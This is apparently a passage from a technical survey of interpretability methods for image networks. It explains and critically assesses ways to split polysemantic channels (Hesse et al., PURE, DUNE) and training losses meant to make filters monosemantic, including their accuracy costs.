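In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) first looked for channels that matter to more than one class. For each image, they estimated how much every channel in the layer contributed to the score for the correct class. They counted a channel as relevant to a class if it supplied more than 3% of the total in over 75% of that class's training images. The layer has 2,048 channels, so an equal share would be about 0.05%.

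A channel can be relevant to two classes and still respond to only one thing. A channel for floppy ears, for instance, could help with several breeds of dog. Hesse and colleagues therefore compared what drives the channel in each class. For one image, the relevance of channel $i$ in the previous layer to channel $c$ is

$$R_i = \sum_{p} a_i(p)\;\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i(p)}\sum_{q} a_c(q)$$

where $p$ and $q$ run over the positions in the two grids. Each activation of channel $i$ is multiplied by the amount that channel $c$ would rise if that activation rose a little. With a 1 by 1 filter and no activation function in between, this is simply the activation times the weight, added up over positions.

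Averaging over the training images of a class gives a list of relevances, with one number for each earlier channel. The cosine similarity of the lists for two classes, $r$ and $s$, is

$$\cos(r, s) = \frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 if the same earlier channels drive the channel in the same proportions for both classes, and 0 if the two classes have no driving channels in common. Hesse and colleagues call a channel polysemantic for a pair of classes if the similarity is below 0.5. Their main example, channel 1660, only just qualifies, with a similarity of 0.47 for digital clocks and cauliflower. If each class relied on 16 equally strong earlier channels, a similarity of 0.47 would mean that the classes shared seven or eight of them.

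The researchers picked the threshold by hand, with some help from WordNet. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, they compared the cosine similarity with the distance between the class names in WordNet's hierarchy. Almost all pairs with a similarity below 0.5 had names that were far apart. The criterion is therefore unlikely to split a channel for two similar breeds of dog, but this doesn't show that 0.5 is a natural boundary. The criterion also depends on class labels, so it can't detect a channel that responds to two unrelated things within the same class.

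### Three channels in place of one

Hesse and colleagues split a channel by adding a layer in which three new channels replace it. They give each new channel a copy of the original channel's weights, then delete some from each copy. The first copy loses the weights from earlier channels that mainly matter for cauliflower, the second loses those that mainly matter for clocks, and the third, called the residual, loses both sets.

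Let $A$ be the total input from the clock channels, $B$ the total from the cauliflower channels and $S$ the total from the rest. The original channel computes $A + B + S$. The two new channels compute $A + S$ and $B + S$, which counts $S$ twice, so the network subtracts the residual:

$$(A + S) + (B + S) - S = A + B + S$$

The original channel gets its old value back, and the rest of the network runs as before.

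An earlier channel counts as mainly relevant to cauliflower if its relevance to cauliflower, multiplied by a factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1, is larger than its relevance to clocks. With $\rho = 0.5$, it has to be more than twice as relevant to cauliflower as to clocks. A program chooses the $\rho$ that best separates the activations of the two new channels on the training images.

Hesse and colleagues tested the split on new photographs. On pictures of clocks, the first new channel closely followed the original while the second stayed mostly inactive. On pictures of cauliflower, the reverse happened. They then split every channel in the layer that met the criterion. The table shows the average activation of the new channels as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

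| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

A negative value means the inputs to the new channel, on balance, count against it. Since the sum is supposed to be exact, the two new channels minus the residual should come to 100% in each row. The reported averages come to 105% and 104%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

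The separation is clear, but the method makes this likely, because each new channel has lost the inputs that matter most for the other class and the program tuned $\rho$ to keep the two apart. The separation also holds on new photographs, so it isn't limited to the training images. This adds little to what the criterion had already established, that the two classes drive the original channel through partly different inputs.

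The zero in the last column is also weaker evidence than it looks for Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the residual carries hardly any information. If $\rho$ is close to 1, nearly every earlier channel goes to one side or the other, even if it is almost equally relevant to both, so few inputs are left for the residual.

Because the new channels are part of the network, researchers can compute feature visualisations for them. The picture for the original channel 1660 mixed pieces of clocks with cauliflower patterns. The pictures for the new channels were more distinct, although some cauliflower was still faintly visible in the one for clocks. Hesse and colleagues think the inputs that the two new channels share may be responsible.

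### PURE: sorting the images that activate a channel

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues had used the same idea a year earlier in *PURE* (2024), without class labels or changes to the network. They studied the second-to-last layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each channel, they took the 100 ImageNet test images that activated it most and calculated the relevance of every channel in the previous layer for each image. They then used k-means to group images with similar relevances into two clusters. Each cluster defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the one whose average relevances are closest to its own.

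Splitting channels separated some odd combinations. One channel in ResNet-50 responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

To test the split, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the channel, then used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were within each cluster and how different they were between clusters. PURE did better on both measures than an earlier method that clusters images by the activations of the whole layer, which reflect everything in a photograph. For example, one channel responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its layer's activations also varied with whether the picture contained a boat or an airplane. The relevances are largely unaffected by such differences, because boats and airplanes don't activate that channel.

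Splitting the images made each cluster much more uniform for a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, which suggests that these channels are polysemantic. The gain in uniformity was smaller for the rest. K-means with two clusters, like NeurFlow's clustering, divides the images of every channel, so the number of channels counted as polysemantic depends on how large a gain one requires.

Channel 271 in the same layer responds to toy windmills and to dog ears, so a person who saw only the top images could easily call it polysemantic. CLIP puts the windmills and ears in separate groups, but the relevances don't. Dreyer and colleagues think the channel detects triangular shapes, which occur in both. They ask whether a method should separate things that look different to people or things that are different to the network.

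### DUNE: dividing the weights

PURE sorts images but leaves the channel whole, so researchers have no separate part to switch off. *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) combines PURE's unlabelled clustering with new units in a method called DUNE, which an earlier version of the paper called ELUDe. DUNE applies to fully connected layers and to convolutions with 1 by 1 filters.

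For each unit, DUNE collects the positions, across all images, at which the unit is most active. At each position, it multiplies every input by its weight to get a list of contributions, then scales the list to length 1 so that only the proportions matter. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then looks for dense groups of similar lists. It determines how many groups there are and leaves out lists that don't clearly belong to any. If it finds only one group, DUNE leaves the unit unchanged.

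DUNE next creates one part for each group and divides the original weights among the parts. If an input contributes clearly more in one group than in the others, that group's part gets the whole weight. If several groups stand out, their parts share the weight. If none stands out, all parts get equal shares.

For example, a unit might have the weights (2, 1, 3). Some images give it the inputs (1, 1, 0), so the contributions are (2, 1, 0). Other images give it (0, 1, 1), so the contributions are (0, 1, 3). The table shows the scaled contributions and the weights DUNE would assign with a margin of $\rho = 0.5$.

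| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weight | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Typical contribution in group 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Typical contribution in group 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Weight in part 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight in part 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |

Input 1 contributes only in the first group and input 3 only in the second, so each goes to one part. Input 2 contributes 0.45 in the first group and 0.32 in the second. Because 0.32 is more than half of 0.45, the parts share its weight equally.

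For the input (1, 1, 0), the original unit computes 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Part 1 computes 2.5 and part 2 computes 0.5, which add up to 3. For (0, 1, 1), the original computes 4, and the parts compute 0.5 and 3.5. DUNE also divides the bias into shares that add up to the original bias. It doesn't need a residual because it never uses a weight twice.

HDBSCAN makes the number of parts less arbitrary than a fixed choice of two, but the analyst still influences it. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the minimum group size, or the number of positions collected, until DUNE produced about as many units as the methods they compared it with. In one run on the vision transformer DINOv2, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units. Only a few hundred of 2,048 stood out in the ResNet-50, but the networks and criteria differ too much for a direct comparison. Because DUNE treats each unit separately, parts of different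 units can respond to the same concept.

### Monosemanticity and faithfulness

A sparse autoencoder can be inserted into a network so that the later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activations. If the reconstruction is faithful, the network's predictions hardly change. Allowing more entries to be active at once usually makes the reconstruction more faithful, but each entry is then less likely to stand for one thing. Bağcı and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness, and designed DUNE to avoid it.

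They measured monosemanticity in three ways:

- **Judges' rank.** Three vision-language models compared the nine images that most activated one unit with the nine for a unit from another method, and picked the set that was more coherent. The methods are ranked by how often they won.
- **C-Score.** This is the average similarity of the 100 images that most activate a unit, measured in the network's own activations, with more weight on the strongest.
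- **SIM@1.** A program chooses the single concept that best explains a unit and uses it to predict the unit's activations on new images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, as a percentage.

They measured faithfulness by accuracy on ImageNet and by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the layer's activations that a method reproduces. The table gives the results for a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with labels. Semi-NMF is matrix factorisation with the rule about negative numbers that Shafran and colleagues used for language models. PCA, another linear method, keeps the directions in which the activations vary most.

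| Method | Judges' rank (of 12) | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original units | 10 | 36.4 | 11.3 | 85.1% | 100% |
| PCA | 9 | 35.6 | 12.2 | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 8 | 41.9 | 14.6 | 84.9% | 66.9% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 12 | 31.8 | 6.1 | 85.1% | 99.99% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 3 | 56.9 | 32.8 | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 2 | 59.2 | 45.1 | 84.9% | 79.8% |
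| DUNE | 1 | 71.1 | 42.9 | 85.1% | 100% |

The last four columns show the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and coherent units among the sparse autoencoders. The JumpReLU version reproduced the activations almost perfectly but had the least coherent units, while the Archetypal version had much clearer units but lost a fifth of the variation. DUNE reconstructed the activations exactly and had the best rank and C-Score. The Archetypal autoencoder had a higher SIM@1, but its score varied by about eight points between runs, so the difference is weak evidence of an advantage.

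The autoencoders reduced accuracy in this network by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The drop was larger in DINOv2, where the Archetypal autoencoder reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 81.3%.

On DINOv2, DUNE did worse than Semi-NMF with the judges, who preferred DUNE's units in 66.9% of comparisons and Semi-NMF's in 78.1%. But on a CLIP-based measure of how clearly a unit's top images share a theme, DUNE scored 68.0, the original units 59.9, and Semi-NMF 55.9. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to what a person would find coherent.

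Bağcı and colleagues tested only one convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, and DUNE did much less well there. It had the highest C-Score, 32.7, compared with 30.4 for the best autoencoder and 9.9 for the original channels, but the judges ranked it fourth of six, behind three autoencoders. Its SIM@1 was 18.5, almost the same as the 18.2 of the unsplit channels, while the best autoencoder reached 33.0. The best concept for one of DUNE's parts therefore predicted that part's activations hardly better than the best concept for a whole channel predicted the channel's. DUNE's exactness also brought little benefit in this network, because none of the autoencoders lowered accuracy by as much as 0.1 points.

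One reason may be that nothing in DUNE forces its parts to be inactive most of the time. Bağcı and colleagues found a similar result in the language model Gemma 3 270M, where several autoencoders beat DUNE on three of four measures of monosemanticity. Excluding weak activations improved DUNE's scores on those three. A part's strongest responses may share a clear theme even though the part also responds weakly to many other things, much as Zimmermann and colleagues found for ordinary units.

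The DUNE paper compares DUNE with PURE only by listing their properties and gives no scores for PURE. Both methods keep the network's output and need no labels, but only DUNE produces units that a researcher can change. The closest substitute for PURE's scores comes from a version of DUNE that uses k-means, as PURE does, instead of HDBSCAN. On DINOv2, this version had a lower C-Score than standard DUNE (52.7 vs. 64.9) but a slightly higher SIM@1 (35.6 vs. 34.1). These results don't settle which method separates concepts better.

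### What an exact sum proves

It is tempting to read an exact split as a discovery about the network. If the parts add up perfectly, the channel must have consisted of those parts all along. But the sum is exact however one divides the weights. Give part 1 any share $s_j$ of each weight $w_j$, and give part 2 the rest:

$$\sum_j w_j x_j = \sum_j s_j w_j x_j + \sum_j (1 - s_j)\, w_j x_j$$

In the example, the weights (2, 1, 3) could be split into two copies of (1, 0.5, 1.5). For the input (1, 1, 0), each part would compute 1.5, and the total would again be 3. The two parts are identical, so the split separates nothing. A lossless split therefore leaves the total unchanged, but it doesn't show that the network itself distinguishes the parts.

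As a control, Bağcı and colleagues also divided the weights of each DINOv2 unit into random groups, which is just as exact as DUNE. The random groups had a C-Score of 35.7, slightly below the original units' 36.2. Their SIM@1 was 13.4, compared with 10.5 for the original units and 34.1 for DUNE. PCA is also exact if it keeps every direction, but that version scored lower than the original units on both measures. DUNE's advantage on DINOv2 must therefore come from how it groups the contributions.

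The network also doesn't keep the parts separate after adding them. It applies ReLU to the channel's total, which can give a different result from applying it to each part first. If the parts are 3 and −1, the total is 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. Applying ReLU to each part first would turn the −1 into 0, and the total would be 3. The next layer receives only the total after ReLU and multiplies it by a single weight for each of its neurons.

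Channel 1660 passed the relevance test for both classes, so it normally raises the scores for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". When a cauliflower activates the channel, the clock score therefore rises too, and the network can give the right answer only because other channels shift the scores towards cauliflower. The information that separates the two concepts is in the earlier layers and in the other channels of the same layer.

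#### Separate inputs

The similarity of 0.47 for channel 1660 and the clusters found by PURE and DUNE are evidence that the network distinguishes the parts, because they show that different earlier channels are involved. The sum of the parts cannot provide this evidence, and a random division lacks it.

A channel can detect one concept through different sets of inputs. The InceptionV1 channels for dog heads facing either way take input from two separate pathways, so DUNE would probably split them, although "dog head" describes both parts. In channel 271, by contrast, things that look unrelated to people share the same inputs. Clustering the inputs shows which pathways activate a channel, but someone still has to judge whether two pathways detect the same concept.

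#### Selective intervention

If the parts carry different concepts, switching one off should affect only the concept it carries. Hesse and colleagues measured activations but didn't switch off either half of channel 1660. One could test this by removing the clock half and measuring accuracy on both classes. Accuracy on cauliflower would almost certainly stay about the same, because the clock half is nearly inactive on those images. The drop in accuracy on clocks would be the informative result, because it would show how much the network relies on that half.

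Bağcı and colleagues intervened in the image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures in words. In each of 2,955 cases, they paired a photograph with an object that the model's original caption mentioned. They asked the model whether the object was in the picture and calculated which units pushed the answer towards "yes". They then changed those units and asked for a new caption. A good intervention removes the chosen object from the caption and keeps the other objects.

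Setting all the supporting DUNE parts to zero removed the object from 69.1% of captions and kept 56.3% of the other objects. The same procedure with the original units removed only 18.9% and kept 77.7%. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 38.9% for DUNE and 14.7% for the original units. Bağcı and colleagues also tried pushing the units to other values and changing fewer of them. The best of the other methods, a Matching Pursuit autoencoder at its best setting, scored 31.9%.

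These results are better evidence than the exact sum, because DUNE's construction doesn't guarantee them. But the separation is far from clean, since nearly half of the other objects disappeared from the captions along with the intended one. Bağcı and colleagues don't report the same test for units split at random. Random splits would also allow finer adjustments, because the parts are smaller, so that control would show how much of the improvement comes from DUNE's choice of parts. The image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision is a transformer, and neither paper on splitting units reports a comparable experiment on a convolutional network.

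## Training filters to carry one concept

Splitting a channel after training does not change the mixture of concepts the network has learned. Some researchers instead add terms to the training loss that make each filter more likely to respond to one thing. The first three methods described here need no labels for parts or regions.

### Three additions to the loss

In 2018, Zhang, Wu and Zhu, in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, set out to make each filter in a late layer stand for one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. For each image, their method finds the position where a filter's activation is highest and compares the whole grid with a template centred there. At a position $d$ steps from the centre, counted along rows and columns, the template for an $n$ by $n$ grid has the value

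$$t = \tau \max\Big(1 - \frac{4d}{n},\; -1\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive constant. On a 14 by 14 grid, the value falls from $\tau$ at the centre to $0.14\tau$ three steps away, turns negative at four steps and stays at $-\tau$ from seven steps onwards. One further template, with $-\tau$ everywhere, describes a grid that should be inactive.

To measure how well a grid fits a template, the method multiplies the two position by position and adds up the products. The added loss is the negative of the mutual information between grids and templates, which measures how clearly a grid points to one template:

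$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T)\, \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x \mid T)$ grows with the fit between grid $x$ and template $T$. Zhang and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that it rewards a filter for being active for only one category of image, and in only one place within each image of that category. An animal's left and right eyes may therefore need separate filters.

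Neither reward compares the image content at a filter's peak across images, so a filter that peaked on a cat's head in one photograph and on its paw in another would satisfy both. The method assumes that a pattern found only once on an animal is probably a part, whereas textures tend to repeat.

The network also multiplies each grid by its template and sets negative results to zero before passing the grid on. On a 14 by 14 grid, this removes everything more than three steps from the peak and leaves at most 25 of the 196 positions.

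Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, assigned several filters to each concept. They divided the filters of every layer into equal groups before training and added three terms to the loss. The first encourages the filters of a group to be active in the same places. It converts each activation into a number $\psi$ between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the filter is active there, and defines the distance between two filters as

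$$D = \frac{2\sum|\psi_1 - \psi_2|}{\sum\psi_1 + \sum\psi_2 + \sum|\psi_1 - \psi_2|}$$

If every $\psi$ is exactly 0 or 1, $D$ equals 1 minus the IoU of the two active regions. For example, two filters that are each active at three positions and share two of them have an IoU of 2/4 and a distance of (2 × 2) / (3 + 3 + 2) = 0.5.

The second term penalises activity far from the centre of a filter's active region. The third replaces weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, with $\sum_g \lVert w_g \rVert$, where $\lVert w_g \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in group $g$. Weight decay weakens as weights shrink, but the new penalty pushes a group toward zero just as hard when it has almost vanished, so training tends to leave only a few strong groups.

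An earlier paper, *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* (Li, Jia and Wang, 2016), instead made the members of a group compete, so that ideally only one would be active at a time. In the first layer, the filters in a group tended to become variations of one another, such as rotated copies.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, let the groups form during training. They define the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two filters as the correlation between their activations, plus 1 to keep it from being negative. For group $k$, let $U_k$ be the total similarity between the group's own filters, and $V_k$ the total similarity between its filters and all the filters in the layer. The added loss is

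$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_k \frac{U_k}{V_k}$$

The loss falls when filters in the same group are active together and filters in different groups are not. After each pass through the training images, a clustering algorithm reassigns the filters to groups. No template restricts the shape of the active region, so a group can come to respond to an irregular part of an animal or to a background region such as the sky. The researchers still choose the number of groups, which is 5 or 16 in most experiments.

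### Do the scores repeat the loss?

A score that rewards the same property as the training loss will rise even if the filters have become no easier to understand. The three studies avoid this problem to different degrees.

#### Templates

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three VGG networks and trained them on three collections of animal photographs. Their main measure, part interpretability, adapts Network Dissection to single images. A filter passes on an image if its active region overlaps a labelled part, such as the head or torso, with an IoU above 0.2. Its score is the highest share of images on which it passes for any one part. On the Pascal VOC Part collection, the modification raised the average score across filters and six animals from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet.

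Part of this gain could come from the loss itself. The active region contains the top 0.5% of a filter's activations, which on a 14 by 14 grid is about one position per image on average. A filter that peaks once in every image can score up to 1. An ordinary filter that responds only to heads seen from the front might have three active positions in a third of the images and none in the rest, so it could not score above 0.33 even if every active position lay on a head. The loss encourages filters to peak once per image, so it can raise the score without making them respond more reliably to a single part. The researchers also scored the new filters after a mask had removed stray activity, a step that ordinary networks lack.

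Their second measure, location instability, is fairer. It is how much the distance between a filter's strongest activation and landmarks such as the head and neck varies between photographs. The filter's own mask can't move the position of that activation, and the loss doesn't use landmarks. In VGG-16, the average standard deviation of the distance fell from 0.139 to 0.096 of the image diagonal, or from about 44 to 30 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. On a collection of bird photographs, it fell from 0.137 to 0.076. This is good evidence that the filters had become more consistent, although a filter that always peaked near the middle of an animal would also be fairly stable.

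#### Groups fixed in advance

Varshneya and colleagues counted unique detectors in each layer with the original Network Dissection procedure and added up the counts across several layers, so a concept found in two layers counts twice.

| Network and training images | Ordinary training | Group penalty only | All three terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 130 | 173 | 185 |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation, Places365 | 148 | 157 | 166 |
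| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 315 | not given | 332 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 259 | not given | 266 |

This comparison is the least circular of the three. Filters that match the same concept count only once, so making the filters in a group agree should, if anything, lower the count. But in the table's first row, which has the largest gain, the group penalty alone accounts for 43 of the 55 additional detectors. The terms for overlap and concentration add the other 12, so agreement within groups was not the main cause of that gain.

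Differences in training could explain the smaller gains. The researchers used trained models from public repositories for the ordinary networks, and they report no repeated runs. The ordinary AlexNet with batch normalisation also had more detectors than the one without, the opposite of what Bau and colleagues found in the last convolutional layer. If details of training can reverse that result, they could also account for a gain of five or seven detectors on ImageNet.

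An artificial test gives clearer evidence. Each image contained two shapes, and a small network had to say only whether one of them was a square. The images involved 15 concepts: three colours, three shapes and their nine combinations. The second layer matched 10 of them after ordinary training and 14 with all three terms. The task did not require telling a red circle from a blue triangle, so the added terms led the network to represent distinctions it did not need. When the network instead had to identify which of the 45 possible pairs of coloured shapes was in the image, it recovered the concepts very well with or without the extra terms.

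#### Groups that form during training

Shen and colleagues applied their method to six VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks, using photographs of birds, other animals and human faces. They measured a filter's inconsistency by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the share of its active region that lies on labelled part $j$, with the background counted as a part. A filter that is always active on heads has an inconsistency of 0, and one that divides its activity equally between heads and torsos has 0.69.

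They also measured diversity, the share of an image's pixels that lie in the active regions of at least 20% of the filters. They varied the activation threshold to compare networks at equal diversity. Their networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and those trained with templates. Ordinary networks were about as inconsistent as grids shuffled between images. The paper plots these results as curves without giving figures for the size of the differences.

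The comparison favours networks whose filters overlap in groups. Suppose a layer has 100 filters, each active on 10% of an image. If they form five groups of 20, and each group has its own region, then each pixel in half of the image lies in the active regions of 20% of the filters, and the diversity is 0.5. If the same filters are spread evenly, each pixel lies in the active regions of only 10% of them, and the diversity is 0. To match the first network's diversity in the second, the researchers must lower the threshold until the active regions are larger, and larger regions tend to include more parts. The loss trains filters to overlap in groups like these, and the researchers set the number of groups to five in the tests on single animals.

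The same arithmetic may explain why ordinary networks did so badly. A diversity of 0.5 requires an average active region of at least 10% of the image, twenty times the share Network Dissection uses. A channel whose strongest activations lie on heads could easily look inconsistent when so many weaker activations also count.

None of the three studies switched off a filter or a group to see which predictions changed. Their scores therefore measure only coactivation, the first of Freiesleben's two conditions. The template mask ensures that a filter's contribution to the answer comes from near its peak, but that contribution may be very small.

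### Neurons reserved for one category

A newer method also divides neurons into groups before training, but reserves each group for one category of image. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, trained a three-layer network on CLIP embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole image. The network is fully connected, not convolutional, and its input has no grid of positions, so its neurons do not form feature groups. The version of CLIP that produces the embeddings is a vision transformer, which isn't convolutional either.

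Each category has its own group of neurons in all three layers. There are 10 categories for one collection of photographs and about 300 for ImageNet. Each layer learns separately, without backpropagation between layers. Each group learns to give a high average squared activation when the input is the sum of two embeddings from its category, and a low one when the second embedding comes from another category.

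Tang and colleagues argue that neurons never exposed to other categories have to learn distinctions within their own. But half of this training signal involves images from other categories, so a neuron can also succeed by detecting its category as a whole.

To test whether the neurons were monosemantic, the researchers had the language model GPT-5.4-mini describe the 20 images that most activated each neuron and summarise in one sentence what they had in common. The model then used the descriptions to judge whether the sentence applied to each image. The alignment score, which is the share of images the sentence applied to, averaged 0.829 over 430 neurons. With a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, the average was 0.824, and the two models agreed on 91% of the judgements.

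The researchers chose these neurons because their top images were especially similar according to CLIP. Twenty similar images are easy to describe in one sentence, so 0.829 is weak evidence about a typical neuron in the network. The judges also tested each sentence on the same images GPT-5.4-mini had used to write it, and a sentence as broad as "an animal outdoors" could score well. The study gives no alignment scores for unselected neurons, an untrained network or a sparse autoencoder, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

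Tang and colleagues also report that deeper layers respond to more abstract concepts. Their examples are eggnog in the first layer, fastening objects such as chains and padlocks in the second, and background water in the third. The evidence for this order is examples judged by eye.

### The cost in accuracy

The convolutional methods usually reduced accuracy slightly. The "One animal" results in the table are for telling a single kind of animal from other images, averaged over the six animals in Pascal VOC Part.

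| Method | Network and task | Ordinary | Modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates | VGG-16, one animal | 98.66% | 95.39% |
| Templates | VGG-16, six animals | 89.71% | 91.60% |
| Groups fixed in advance | AlexNet, Places365 | 51.14% | 50.46% |
| Groups fixed in advance | VGG-16, Places365 | 54.91% | 54.91% |
| Groups fixed in advance | VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.79% | 70.55% |
| Groups formed in training | VGG-16, one animal | 98.66% | 97.12% |
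| Groups formed in training | VGG-16, six animals | 89.71% | 87.51% |
| Groups formed in training | DenseNet-121, six animals | 91.28% | 91.75% |

With templates, VGG-16's error rate on single animals rose from 1.34% to 4.61%, so a drop of about three points in accuracy more than tripled its mistakes. Varshneya and colleagues state that their method reduces accuracy by less than 1% in every case, but their ImageNet figures show losses of about 1.2 points for both AlexNet and VGG-16.

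The improvement with templates on six animals is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues also added a convolutional layer that the ordinary networks apparently lacked, and this layer may have helped. They expect accuracy to fall when a network has to distinguish many categories, because each category then gets only a few filters.

The group-contrastive method loses much more accuracy when it trains a whole network from scratch. It reached 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, while backpropagation reached 87.9% and 65.9%. Most of this gap probably comes from giving up backpropagation, since an earlier method that also trains each layer separately did slightly worse on both datasets.

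### Raising and lowering class selectivity

These methods all try to make units more specialised. *Selectivity considered harmful* tests whether a network benefits from one kind of specialisation, selectivity for classes. Leavitt and Morcos took the selectivity index from the DeepMind ablation study and added its average over the network's convolutional layers, $\mu_{SI}$, to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

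A positive $\alpha$ makes channels more selective during training, and a negative one makes them less selective. The output layer is exempt, because it has to distinguish the classes. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the added term. Reducing selectivity much further lowered accuracy. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 was equally accurate with 2.5 times less selectivity, and lost only about 2 percentage points when the index was close to zero.

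Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting. At the strongest setting reported for ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25%. The template loss also pushes filters towards a single category, so these results are consistent with its lower accuracy on single animals but not with its apparently higher accuracy on six.

A network could get around the penalty by moving its selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. Overall, the maximum fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so those layers may have kept much of their class information in combinations of channels. Network Dissection also finds most object detectors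 in late layers.

A channel that carries one concept can also have low class selectivity, like the imagined animal detector with an index of only 0.29. Penalising class selectivity might encourage features that several classes share. Leavitt and Morcos did not measure whether their networks had more or fewer channels for parts, materials or textures.

Their results are strong evidence that a network can classify images well with little class selectivity in its channels. But the penalty acts throughout training, so the penalised network learns a different way of doing the task, and an ordinary network may still use the selective channels it has. The VGG-16 in the ski-resort experiment depended on a small set of channels, even if another VGG-16 could learn to recognise ski resorts without any like them. Similarly, a filter trained with templates to respond to cat heads shows that a network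 can work with such a filter, but an ordinary network may have nothing like it.
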